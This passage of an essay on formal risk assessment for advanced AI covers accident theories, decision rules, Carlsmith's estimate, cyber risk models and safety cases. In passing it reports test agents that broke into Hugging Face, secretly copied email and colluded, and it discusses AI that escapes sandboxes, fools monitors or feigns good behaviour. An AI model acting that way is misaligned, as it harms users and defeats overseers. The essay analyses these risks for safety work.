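In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy apply the theory to AI and stress that most accidents have several trivial causes, each common enough that they will eventually coincide. An invented example shows why a list of risks won't capture such accidents. Suppose a system can have 100 different small faults, each present on 1% of days and independent of the others. Any given three coincide on only one day in a million. But there are 161,700 possible trios, and if just 1% of them are dangerous, a dangerous one will occur about every 20 months. To list the dangerous trios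 in advance, analysts would have to find 1,617 among the 161,700.

Adding safeguards doesn't always make a system safer, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. In 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added to the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Similarly, OpenAI suspects that the agent that wrote scripts to copy email in secret may have learned to do so from training meant to make models safer.

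### The rival theory

Unlike Perrow, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators asked why some dangerous systems hardly ever fail. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) describes their studies of organisations that run nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and electricity grids. These "high reliability organisations" treat every small failure as a warning, distrust simple explanations and practise improvising. On this view, a well-run organisation can keep even a complex system safe.

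The invented example supports them too. If careful staff make each small fault ten times rarer, any given set of three faults becomes a thousand times rarer, and a dangerous set occurs about once in 1,700 years instead of once every 20 months. The improvement depends on the faults being independent, but a careless manager or an agent looking for weaknesses could cause several at once.

The break-in at Hugging Face gives each side some evidence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) sides with Perrow. OpenAI had expected the agents to work alone, but they left one another messages, including "We are stuck. Perhaps answer online?" *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) says that safety tests on single agents cannot predict collusion or failures that spread from agent to agent. OpenAI could therefore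 have tested each agent thoroughly and still not foreseen what 1,200 of them would do together.

But LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor all say that known methods would have prevented the break-in, and OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until six days after the break-in ended. A high reliability organisation would have been watching for this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that anyone who applies Perrow's theory to an AI system must describe the interactions that actually took place. Otherwise, "normal accident" is a convenient excuse for bad engineering, which Perrow did not intend. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), he distinguished normal accidents from disasters that better managers could have avoided. The cooperation among the agents looks like the kind of surprise he had in mind, while the leaky sandbox looks avoidable.

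Some accidents fit neither theory. *Machine Failing* (2024) describes an American Patriot missile battery that lost track of an incoming missile in the 1991 Gulf War because its computer became less precise the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect soldiers to leave the computer running for so long. Since the fault was already known, an assessor who asked the soldiers how they used the battery might have prevented the failure. Formal assessments are well suited to finding such gaps between what developers expect and what users do.

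### Safe on paper

Even an organisation that begins with good habits may lose them, and *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) uses this to reconcile high reliability theory with Perrow's theory. While nothing goes wrong, everyday practice drifts away from the written procedures. Then something unusual happens, and the staff suddenly have to coordinate closely but no longer can. High reliability theory explains how organisations resist the drift, and Perrow's theory explains what happens once they stop.

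Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, use this to directly challenge safety requirements. The phrase "normalization of deviance" comes from Diane Vaughan, the sociologist who studied the *Challenger* disaster. NASA's engineers had openly recorded O-ring damage on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage look more acceptable, until people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe.

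Opponents' clearest example of the danger of relying on assessments is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing added software that could push the aircraft's nose down, at first only in rare situations. It later gave the software more power and let it depend on a single sensor. Each change was assessed and judged acceptable. Two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after faulty sensor readings triggered the software. Boeing employees had done much of the safety analysis on behalf of the regulator, whose managers overruled concerns raised by their own engineers.

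Barkett and colleagues conclude that a company can complete every safety procedure and still cause a catastrophe, and they see the same pressures in AI companies. This is a serious problem for any law, because it is much easier to make a company file a report than look hard for bad news. But they don't recommend giving up on assessment. One of their proposals is a "pre-mortem", in which staff imagine before a release that the system has failed and work out which decisions led to the failure. They also want safety staff whom commercial managers can't overrule, and outside evaluators who don't need a developer's permission. These measures would help with the 737 MAX problem but would help less with dangers nobody yet understands, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cautions that AI companies will have to go beyond the habits of high reliability organisations.

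### Politics in the numbers

Some critics object more to what analysts do with the gaps in the list than to the gaps themselves. Andy Stirling, a British researcher on science policy, sorts incomplete knowledge by whether we know what could happen and whether we know how likely it is. He speaks of "risk" only when we know both. If we know the outcomes but not their probabilities, he calls it uncertainty, and if people dispute what the outcomes are or how to value them, he calls it ambiguity. If we know neither outcomes nor probabilities, he calls it ignorance. He complains that officials treat all four as risk because risk gives them a number to defend. Budish (2021), in *AI's Risky Business*, cites a 1999 European report by Stirling, in which he found that ignorance and uncertainty were the dominant conditions in managing climate change, chemicals and genetically modified crops.

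Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and politics at Harvard, called methods such as risk assessment "technologies of hubris" in a 2003 essay. She argued that they focus on what experts can measure and that their appearance of objectivity cuts political debate short. She wanted officials to ask who had framed the problem, who was most vulnerable and who would gain or lose.

Analysts have to make political choices before they can calculate anything. For example, one AI system might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people, an average of 1,000 deaths, while another kills nobody but wrongly refuses welfare payments to 100,000 people. An assessor who counts only deaths will rank the first as worse. One who treats a wrongful refusal as a hundredth as bad as a death will rank them equal, and one who treats it as a fiftieth as bad will rank the second as worse. No experiment can show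 which weight is right. Budish gives a real example from climate policy, where the estimated damage depends on how much weight American officials give to foreigners' lives.

The World Trade Organization ruled on this question in the 1990s, after the United States challenged a European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The first panel held that a risk assessment was a scientific exercise and should exclude social value judgments. The appeal judges also found the ban improper, but said that an assessment could consider risks in "human societies as they actually exist", including factors that cannot be measured in a laboratory.

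Kaminski (2023), in *The Developing Law of AI*, applies the criticism to AI law, arguing that technical debates can hide decisions about values from the voters who should control them, as when programmers argue about which formula captures "fairness". Officials may also replace what they don't know with a convenient number. She describes an American agency that assumed solid nuclear waste would never escape from its burial site, in effect setting the probability at zero. But the rock had cracks that let water through, and plutonium can travel in water.

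A formal risk assessment gives authority to whoever produces its numbers. In AI, this would usually be the company that wants to release the system, because it holds most of the data.

These are good reasons to distrust a number presented alone, but a verbal judgment can hide values just as well. An official who calls a risk "acceptable" has also decided whose harm counts and how much, but without stating any weights that others could dispute. Critics were able to discover that the fairness formulas conflicted partly because programmers had written them down precisely. The nuclear agency's mistake was also easy to identify once somebody asked what probability of escape it had assumed. In the welfare example, the assessor could publish the ranking under several weights and show that it reverses at a weight of one hundredth.

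Budish prefers a qualitative approach in which the people affected help to define the risk as well as respond to it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) similarly proposes opening AI research to "extended peers" through public audits, community criticism and attempts to break the systems. It draws on the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, who argued in 1993 that ordinary peer review is not enough when facts are uncertain, stakes are high and decisions are urgent. Such discussions are better than equations for deciding what to protect but much worse for establishing whether a monitor that misses one attack in a hundred is good enough, so a sensible requirement would include both. It would also have to prevent whoever can afford to send the most people from dominating the discussion.

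### Learning by trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected to requiring proof of safety in advance. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he argued that people learn what is dangerous mainly by trying things and correcting their mistakes. A rule that allows no trial until it is proven harmless, which he called "trial without error", prevents the experience that could show whether it is harmless. He also thought such rules can make people less safe overall, because new technology and the wealth it brings protect them against many dangers.

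In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) applies this argument to AI. He mainly opposes a global AI regulator and bans or pauses on development, but he also criticises a proposal for "unlawfulness by default", under which developers would have to show that a system is not harmful before deploying it. He lists the hidden harms of refusing permission, such as products that never appear, higher prices and fewer jobs, and cites a history claiming that regulation "clobbered the learning curve" for nuclear power and advanced aviation. Sweeping controls might also create new dangers, including mass surveillance, hostility between nations and the loss of technologies that would have reduced existing risks.

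Protecting people from a new technology can also keep them from learning how to live with it. AEI compares AI rules to nineteenth-century red flag laws, which required someone to walk in front of a motor vehicle to warn people. As long as someone was there to warn them, people didn't have to learn how to behave around faster vehicles.

The Foundation for American Innovation cites the response to the Morris worm, which spread across the internet in 1988. Experts met within days to discuss what had gone wrong, and the first Computer Emergency Response Team followed within weeks. It began with four part-time workers, and building an international network of such teams took until about 2005. The foundation thinks society should treat small AI accidents as similar opportunities to build up its ability to respond, instead of banning whole categories of experiment. Perrow drew nearly the opposite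 lesson from his own theory, suggesting that society might redesign or abandon some technologies whose accidents it could not prevent.

Trial and error works only if people notice the error and survive it. NASA's shuttle became much safer after each of its two fatal accidents because engineers could study what had happened. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance each year of a serious accident, and engineers learn enough from each accident to halve that chance. The technology gets safer after each accident, provided people survive to make the changes. But if the first accident would kill everyone, there is a 65% chance that it happens within ten years.

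Defenders of trial and error can answer that small accidents often come before large ones and reveal the same weaknesses, as the Hugging Face incident did. But this argument depends on the worst failures giving some warning, and a system capable of seizing control might also be able to behave well until it could succeed. The Foundation for American Innovation concedes that criminals who build swarms of agents on purpose will not publish their methods, and that the world doesn't have another two decades to prepare. Even Thierer accepts that some uses of AI, such as pervasive automated policing with facial recognition, may need precaution.

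The objection is also stronger against licensing than against assessment. A duty to write down the dangers doesn't stop anyone from running trials, and a well-built sandbox is meant to keep a trial's errors survivable. AEI's own test for blocking a technology is whether "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent. Officials can't judge that without some estimate of how bad the next error could be.

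### Extinction as a cost

Other critics argue that a formal assessment would do too little. Once analysts assign extinction a probability and a monetary value, a company can look for benefits large enough to outweigh it. Kaminski observes that risk regulation normally accepts a technology and then tries to make it safer, so regulators never consider whether anyone should use it at all. She recommends that lawmakers also consider bans, licences and the power to withdraw a licence when harm appears.

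Jackson and colleagues point to an older tradition of refusing this kind of trade. The treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines prohibit the weapons rather than requiring governments to keep the risk below a certain level. Someone who takes the same view of superintelligence may say that no company has the right to risk everyone's lives, however low the risk or large the benefit.

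This is a coherent moral position, and a low probability doesn't refute it. But "whatever the odds" can't be taken literally, because almost any activity has some tiny chance of contributing to a disaster. Somebody has to decide which dangers are credible enough for the prohibition to apply. People had seen what poison gas and landmines do before they banned them. With superintelligence, lawmakers would have to work out which systems could cause a catastrophe, and how, before they could write the ban. They would then have done the first half of a risk assessment, even if they refused to do the rest.

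### The precautionary principle

People who want protection before there is proof usually appeal to the precautionary principle. It has no official text, and Budish notes that its dozens of versions differ in important ways. The best-known version, from the Rio Declaration of 1992, says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm.

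This is a weak form of the principle. It removes one excuse for doing nothing, but governments should still compare costs with benefits, since the measures must be cost-effective. Few people would reject it, though it gives little help in deciding hard cases, such as whether to halt AI development for a long time. A strong form forbids an activity until its developers have shown that it is safe, in some versions regardless of the cost. The 2025 petition to ban superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be developed safely comes close to this.

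The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including inaction. It forbids releasing an AI system that diagnoses illness, because the system may harm patients, and it also forbids keeping the system from doctors, because other patients may die without it. The same problem arises with extinction, because advanced AI might kill everyone or might help people survive an engineered plague. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

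Its defenders can reply that the two sides are rarely equal. A government can usually end a mistaken delay, though it can't bring back the people who died waiting, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. Sunstein himself proposed a narrower "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for cases where some outcomes would be catastrophic and nobody can give them probabilities. People may then reasonably guard against the worst case, as long as they consider the burdens and new dangers the precaution creates. To follow this advice, a government needs a list of the worst outcomes of each option, so it also needs assessment.

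### Deciding without agreed probabilities

Precaution aims to prevent harm, while resilience is the ability to detect harm, limit it and recover. Wildavsky preferred resilience when people know little about what is coming. It can't help after a disaster that nobody survives, but it suits a technology whose possible failures have not all been identified, because the same measures can work against many of them. Backup power and offline records, for example, help a hospital whether a rogue agent, a criminal or a software bug causes the disruption.

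Robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed, tries to avoid the dispute over probabilities. Analysts test each policy in many imagined futures and look for those in which it fails. They then revise it and favour the version that does tolerably well in most futures, even if it is the best in none. Jackson and colleagues give a reason to think this could work for AI. Two risk models may give very different estimates of the expected damage and still rank the same safeguards in the same order. But analysts choose the futures, so this method will also omit any failure that nobody imagined.

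A government's choice can depend heavily on the rule it uses to decide. Suppose it must either let companies proceed with a new technology or make them delay. On an arbitrary scale, proceeding yields 100 if the technology is safe and −1,000 if it is dangerous. Delaying yields 60 if it is safe, because the benefits come late, and 20 if it is dangerous, because researchers have time to find the problem.

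If p is the probability that the technology is dangerous, the average results are:

Proceed: 100 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p = 100 − 1,100p

Delay: 60 × (1 − p) + 20 × p = 60 − 40p

The two are equal when p is 40/1,060, or about 3.8%. Above that, a government that goes by expected value should delay. It would narrowly choose to proceed if it used the AI experts' median of 3% for extinction, but would delay if it used the 5% in the 2023 survey of researchers. The decision therefore depends heavily on figures that hardly anyone trusts to within a few points.

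Other rules need no probability. Maximin picks the option with the best worst case, and 20 is better than −1,000, so it favours delay. Minimax regret measures how far each option could fall short of the best available result, and picks the one with the smallest maximum shortfall. A government that proceeds with a dangerous technology gets −1,000 when it could have had 20, a regret of 1,020. A government that delays a safe one gets 60 when it could have had 100, a regret of 40, so this rule also favours delay. Both rules give this answer at any chance of danger above zero, even one in a trillion. This is a serious weakness, because a government that always followed them would give up many useful things to avoid dangers that almost certainly don't exist.

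The answers also depend on the payoffs, which somebody has to choose:

| Version | Proceed (safe / dangerous) | Delay (safe / dangerous) | Expected value favours delay above | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 / −1,000 | 60 / 20 | 3.8% | Delay | Delay |
| The disaster is a thousand times worse | 100 / −1,000,000 | 60 / 20 | 0.004% | Delay | Delay |
| Delay loses most of a much larger benefit | 2,000 / −1,000 | 60 / 20 | 66% | Delay | Proceed |
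| A careless rival goes ahead during the delay | 100 / −1,000 | 60 / −1,100 | Never | Proceed | Proceed |

People who fear extinction mostly have the second row in mind. Thierer's view is closer to the last row, because he expects other countries to keep developing AI whatever the United States does. In that row, even the most cautious rule favours going ahead. Two governments that use the same rule and agree on every probability could still reach opposite decisions because they expect different behaviour from their rivals.

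Assessors who treat extinction as infinitely bad can't use expected value to choose between building a technology and delaying it if both could lead to extinction. Any option with some chance of extinction has an expected value of minus infinity, and delay carries such a chance if a rival might build the technology in the meantime.

The example also leaves out staged release, an option governments often have, which starts with a few closely monitored users. Suppose it yields 90 if the technology is safe and −10 if it is dangerous. In the original version, staged release then has the best expected value whenever the chance of danger is between 1% and 50%. It also has the smallest maximum regret, at 30, though delay is still the maximin choice. A supporter of robust decision making would like staged release because it does fairly well either way. These results depend on the −10, which assumes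 that the people monitoring the release will notice the danger and stop in time. If the first few copies of a dangerous system could hide what they were doing or escape, the true figure would be close to −1,000, and a staged release would be little safer than proceeding at once.

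## What does a formal risk assessment of advanced AI look like?

The first formal assessments of advanced AI focused on the worst outcome, and most of their numbers had to come from the assessors' judgment. More recent ones mostly cover smaller harms, such as ransomware, for which there is at least some evidence.

### A fault tree and six premises

In 2017 the risk analysts Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum published a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by superintelligence. Roughly, the catastrophe requires that somebody build a system that could improve itself into a superintelligence, that people fail to contain it, and that its goals be unsafe. Barrett and Baum took these conditions from existing writing and marked where people could intervene, for example with better containment. They left estimating the probabilities to later work.

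Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, assessed one route to catastrophe in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). In this scenario, AI systems that can plan and understand their situation seek power that nobody meant them to have. He split the scenario into six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

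| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
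| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, then raised it to more than 10% in 2022. Small changes to the premises' probabilities can move it that far. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five gives 12%, and subtracting ten from each gives 1.8%. Hardly anyone could say with confidence whether the third premise deserves 40% or 50%.

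### Whether more steps mean less risk

One criticism of Carlsmith's method is that splitting a claim into more steps tends to lower the final probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican nominee. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination.

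Part of the problem is that passing one stage makes the next more likely. A candidate who survives the early primaries has shown that some doubts about him were wrong, so his chance at the next stage should be higher than it looked at the start. People also dislike giving very high probabilities. A cautious writer who never goes above 80% will put a claim with five steps at no more than 33%, one with ten steps at 11%, and one with twenty at about 1%, even if every step is almost certain. Nate Soares made this objection to Carlsmith's report.

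The same habit can also exaggerate a risk. Suppose people will be safe only if researchers learn to control AI, every leading company uses their methods, nobody steals a dangerous model, and governments keep AI out of their nuclear forces. Someone who gives each of these an 80% chance will conclude there is a 59% chance of disaster.

Carlsmith gave conditional probabilities and put the last premise at 95%, so he wasn't just avoiding high numbers. He also covered only one route to disaster, and any others would add to the total. An assessor can reasonably check the result by estimating the total directly before multiplying the steps. If the two answers are far apart, at least one is wrong, and the assessor can look for the mistake.

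### What single values hide

"Dissolving AI Risk", a 2022 Effective Altruism Forum essay by a writer called Froolow, criticised Carlsmith's use of a single value for each premise. Froolow replaced each value with a spread of estimates and combined them by simulation. The main result was a 1.6% risk, well below the risk calculated from single values.

An invented example shows how a spread of possible probabilities can make such a difference. Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, and the evidence suggests that each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. An assessor who uses the average of 50% for every step gets an overall probability of 1.6%. But in the typical case, where three steps are at 10% and three at 90%, the overall probability is only 0.07%. There is a 1 in 64 chance that all six are at 90%, which would make the catastrophe 53% likely. That one combination accounts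 for more than half of the 1.6%.

However, the spread doesn't change the average if the steps are independent, because the average of the product then equals the product of the averages. Froolow's low figure comes from using the geometric mean, which gives much less weight to the few very dangerous combinations. A government that wants to know how many deaths to expect needs the ordinary average, so the essay gives it little reason to worry less. The essay better supports funding research, because finding out which combination applies could change the estimate enormously.

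Independence is also a doubtful assumption. If the same unknown fact about AI made all six probabilities in the example high or low together, there would be an even chance that all six were 90%. The average risk would then be about 27%, or 17 times as high as if the steps were independent.

### Sorting risks into bands

Carlsmith assessed a single route, while Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to cover many in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, using a method they call PRA for AI. They compare the task to assessing a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

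In the method described by Jackson and colleagues, the assessor starts from a list of a system's "aspects", sorted by category, rather than a diagram of its parts. The aspects include the system's capabilities, the subjects it knows about, its affordances (what it has access to, such as a bank account or the internet) and the parts of society it could affect. The assessor goes through the list and asks what harm each aspect could lead to, alone or combined with others. The method considers both competence and incompetence, since an AI system good at chemistry could help a poisoner, while one bad at it could poison someone by accident.

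The assessor then traces a path from each aspect to the harm, working forwards from the system and backwards from the damage. Testing helps show which paths are realistic. For instance, if the assessor suspects that a system could get into private files, testers can check whether it does.

The assessor gives each path a band for likelihood and another for severity, each often a factor of ten wide, and records the evidence and assumptions behind them. A workbook combines the bands into a report card. Suppose the assessor estimates that an accident has between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and would kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people. The average is then between 0.1 and 10 deaths a year. This is precise enough to rank the accident below one that would kill thousands a year on average, but not to decide whether it meets a limit of one death a year.

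Probability bands reflect the uncertainty better than a figure of 5.1%, but the assessor still has to choose them, mostly by judgment if the event has no precedent, and the true probability may lie outside the chosen band. The list of aspects makes it harder to overlook a whole type of hazard, though the assessor may still miss how a hazard would lead to harm.

### Nine experts and a ransomware attack

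SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, builds detailed numerical estimates of narrower dangers. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) complain that AI companies mostly just measure what their models can do. A high score on a hacking test doesn't show how many attacks will follow or how much they will cost. The researchers want every estimate to be part of a scenario that traces how the capability leads to the harm.

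*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk from nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. In an invented example, 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success causes $200,000 of damage, for a total of $20 million a year. If AI raised each of the four factors by half, the total would rise fivefold, to about $101 million.

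The project's most detailed scenario was ransomware attacks on small firms by criminals of middling skill. Of the 43 cybersecurity specialists invited, nine took part. They estimated, for example, how likely an attacker would be to complete a particular step with help from an AI model that could solve test problems up to a certain difficulty. Each expert answered about 50 questions, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty, and gave a best guess, a range and reasons for each. The experts then discussed their answers and gave a second set. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's shorter account of the project, this scenario alone took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

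The experts expected better AI to increase the damage, but they were also less certain as the imagined AI became more capable. Some answers were odd. One expert, who apparently overlooked the starting figure for attackers without AI, gave a figure for attackers with AI that was only a third as large.

Murray and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the exercise for the other eight scenarios, so they had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five experts instead. They tested this method on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When these were multiplied together, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. Eight of the nine results therefore come from a method that gave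 much lower totals than human experts in the only scenario where the two could be compared.

The estimates implied that the AI of late 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead or slow down skilled attackers, but the apparent reduction arose partly because their estimates could leave out rare, expensive attacks. Suppose the original estimate gives a 90% chance that an attack costs $1 million and a 10% chance that it costs $100 million, an average of $10.9 million. A simulated expert who ignores the rare expensive attack might say attacks with AI cost about $2 million. The average then falls by more than 80%, even though the ordinary attack costs twice as much.

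Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. They assumed that defenders would not improve, and they left out AI companies' safeguards on their models because determined attackers can often get around them. They hope the comparisons will be more useful than the totals. For example, the step at which attackers fail most often changes as AI improves, which could help defenders decide what to strengthen next.

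### Asking about the parts or the whole

A critic of SaferAI's account doubted that the multiplication was worth the trouble. He would rather describe a new AI model to cybersecurity experts and ask them directly how much damage it would do in a year. The experts can then allow for things the calculation leaves out, such as more criminals entering a business that has become profitable, or firms spending more on defence as their losses mount. He also thought SaferAI was wrong to value the agreement that narrow questions produce. If experts agree on the parts but not on the total, they must disagree with how SaferAI combined the parts, and the calculation hides that disagreement.

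SaferAI's researchers replied that experts answering one broad question may imagine quite different attacks, while a narrow question ensures they all judge the same thing. They cited studies, mostly from the 1980s and 1990s, in which splitting a question improved the estimates. They also admitted that the gain might be lost when they combined the answers, and said they would like to use both methods and compare them.

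In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) studied worms that destroy data, like WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017, which they estimate cost about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively. Very few people can find the kind of software flaw that such a worm needs. Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers find such a flaw within three months.

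Multiplying people's estimates of the parts gave an increase of roughly $1–10 billion a year in the expected damage from the first major worm. When the same people estimated the overall risk directly, they thought it would rise threefold to fivefold. The median expert and the median superforecaster broadly agreed on the size of the risk, but people disagreed widely about some of the parts, such as how willing governments would be to release a worm.

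This is only limited reassurance that the calculation isn't wildly wrong, because each round of the survey had just 17 to 21 participants, and all of them had read a draft of the report, which may have made their answers more alike. The median expert expected AI to reach the level in question in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti thought both dates looked too late by the time the report came out in July 2026, because a new model from Anthropic had become so much better at exploiting software flaws.

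### Networks that change with the evidence

A risk threshold requires a risk estimate that can be updated with new evidence. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends using Bayesian networks for this. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each effect has a table giving its probability for every combination of its causes. When a test result arrives, the rules of probability determine how much the other probabilities in the network should change.

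In an invented example, a government will suspend an AI model if the chance that it leads to a disastrous cyberattack within a year is above 5%. Assessors think there is a 10% chance that the model can really help skilled attackers. If it can, they put the chance of such an attack at 20%, and if it can't, at 1%. The overall risk is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1%, or 2.9%, so the model stays in use.

Then the model passes a hard hacking test. A dangerous model would pass 80% of the time, and a harmless one 20% of the time. The chance that this model is dangerous becomes:

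(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 31%

The risk of a disaster rises to 6.8%, and the government suspends the model. But if harmless models would pass the test 40% of the time, the risk would rise only to 4.5%, and the model would stay in use. The decision depends on how often a harmless model passes, which the assessors may never have measured, but they can at least see from the network that this is the figure to check.

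Bayesian networks can also represent links between steps, so an assessor doesn't have to assume that an AI model's skill at one part of an attack is unrelated to its skill at the next. But each yes-or-no cause doubles the number of probabilities an event needs. An event with three causes needs eight, and one with ten needs 1,024, most of which an expert would have to guess. A standard network also can't contain loops, but in a real conflict attackers and defenders respond to each other.

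### Safety cases

A safety case applies to a system in a given context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). For example, a company might claim that a new agent can't do serious harm during a test. To support this, it could argue that the agent can't leave its sandbox, that a monitor would detect an attempt to leave, and that staff would shut the agent down in time. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, such as records of how quickly staff reacted in drills, and a reviewer can challenge any of them.

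In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the main arguments AI developers can make that a system is safe. A developer can argue that the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it would behave well even if it could do harm. The first argument is the easiest to support with tests, but it will fail as systems become more capable. The third is the hardest to support, because a system that only pretends to behave well would produce much of the same evidence. Developers could eventually also rely on the judgment of other AI systems, but they would first have to show that those systems were trustworthy.

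OpenAI proposed in September 2026 to require safety cases before frontier training runs could continue. This would move the check from a model's release to its development, which makes sense given that the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. The safety case would also be harder to write, because the company would have to argue that an unfinished system is safe. Evidence that a half-trained model is too weak to be dangerous could be out of date a few weeks later, so one safety case at the start of a long run would not be enough.

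Safety cases are more likely than the other methods to miss a danger, because the company chooses the claim and then looks for evidence to support it, and may never examine a danger that the claim doesn't mention. Touzet et al. and Jackson et al. both point out that a safety case isn't designed to cover every scenario or to estimate how likely each one is. Both want risk models to supply evidence for safety cases. In the example, the claim that staff would shut the agent down in time is much more convincing if somebody has estimated how often they would fail to.

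### What a biology experiment could and couldn't measure

Most of the methods above depend on an estimate of how much AI helps someone to do harm, which researchers can sometimes measure. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with little experience a series of laboratory biology tasks. Some of the participants had help from mid-2025 AI models. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

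These percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. With so few successes, the trial would probably not have detected even a doubling of the success rate, so it can't show that AI made no difference. The trial is still good evidence that these models did not enable most beginners to do the work.

In a statistical model fitted to the results afterwards, AI made people an estimated 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made them about a quarter less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely.

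That range becomes much wider in a longer calculation. If an assessor applies the same effect to each of five steps in an attack, the central estimate is that AI makes the attack 1.4⁵, or about 5, times as likely to succeed. At the low end of the range, AI cuts the chance of success by more than three-quarters, and at the high end, it makes success more than 120 times as likely. The high figure is possible only if the attack was very unlikely to succeed without AI, since no probability can exceed 100%. The original estimate comes from a careful experiment with 153 people, and most figures in AI risk models rest on much less evidence.

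The trial also tested models that developers have since replaced. By the time researchers have recruited and trained participants, run the experiment and published the results, those results describe an earlier generation of AI.

### What the workshop left unsolved

Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop whose 22 experts could not agree on how many scenarios are enough. In cybersecurity, assessors at least share a public catalogue of the steps attackers use, which helps them notice gaps. Nobody has made an equivalent for biological attacks or loss of control. Adding detail to each scenario doesn't necessarily help, because every extra step needs another figure, and a complicated calculation built on poor data can look more accurate than it is.

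Finding people to supply the figures is also difficult. An expert on pathogens may know little about AI, and few people know enough about both. Superforecasters are easier to find, but nobody has shown that their skill extends to such technical questions. AI models are cheap and quick, and some participants thought they could be useful, but asking AI to assess the dangers of AI is somewhat circular. A more capable model might also detect the purpose of the question and give a misleading answer.

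The experts found it even harder to say how to check the results. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes, which the risk models are meant to help prevent. Even for cybercrime, estimates of past damage vary widely between sources, and SaferAI had not yet tested its risk models against real incidents when it published them. Comparisons will get harder as more criminals use AI, because researchers will no longer be able to observe attacks made without it.

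The workshop did suggest partial checks. Assessors can vary each input to see how much the answer changes. If it hardly changes, an error in that input matters less. They can also test a single step with an experiment like Hong's, then correct the figure for that step. These checks can expose a bad calculation, but one that passes them all can still leave out the most important danger.

Another suggestion was to build several risk models with different assumptions and compare them, as weather forecasters do. Agreement between the models would justify more confidence only if they tended to make different mistakes. For example, two models that rely on the same hacking test could agree but both be wrong if the test is flawed.

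An assessment also needs someone to keep it up to date. The experts recommended recording the assumption behind each figure and revising the assessment whenever an important assumption no longer holds, for example after the release of a much more capable AI model. A fixed yearly review could come months too late. The experts doubted that the field has enough people and money to make these revisions promptly.

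### Which risks assessors can model now

Assessors can assess ordinary cybercrime most fully because they have records of past attacks, a shared list of steps, and losses they can count in dollars. Even then, they can at best estimate roughly how much the risk increases and rank the steps where defences would help most.

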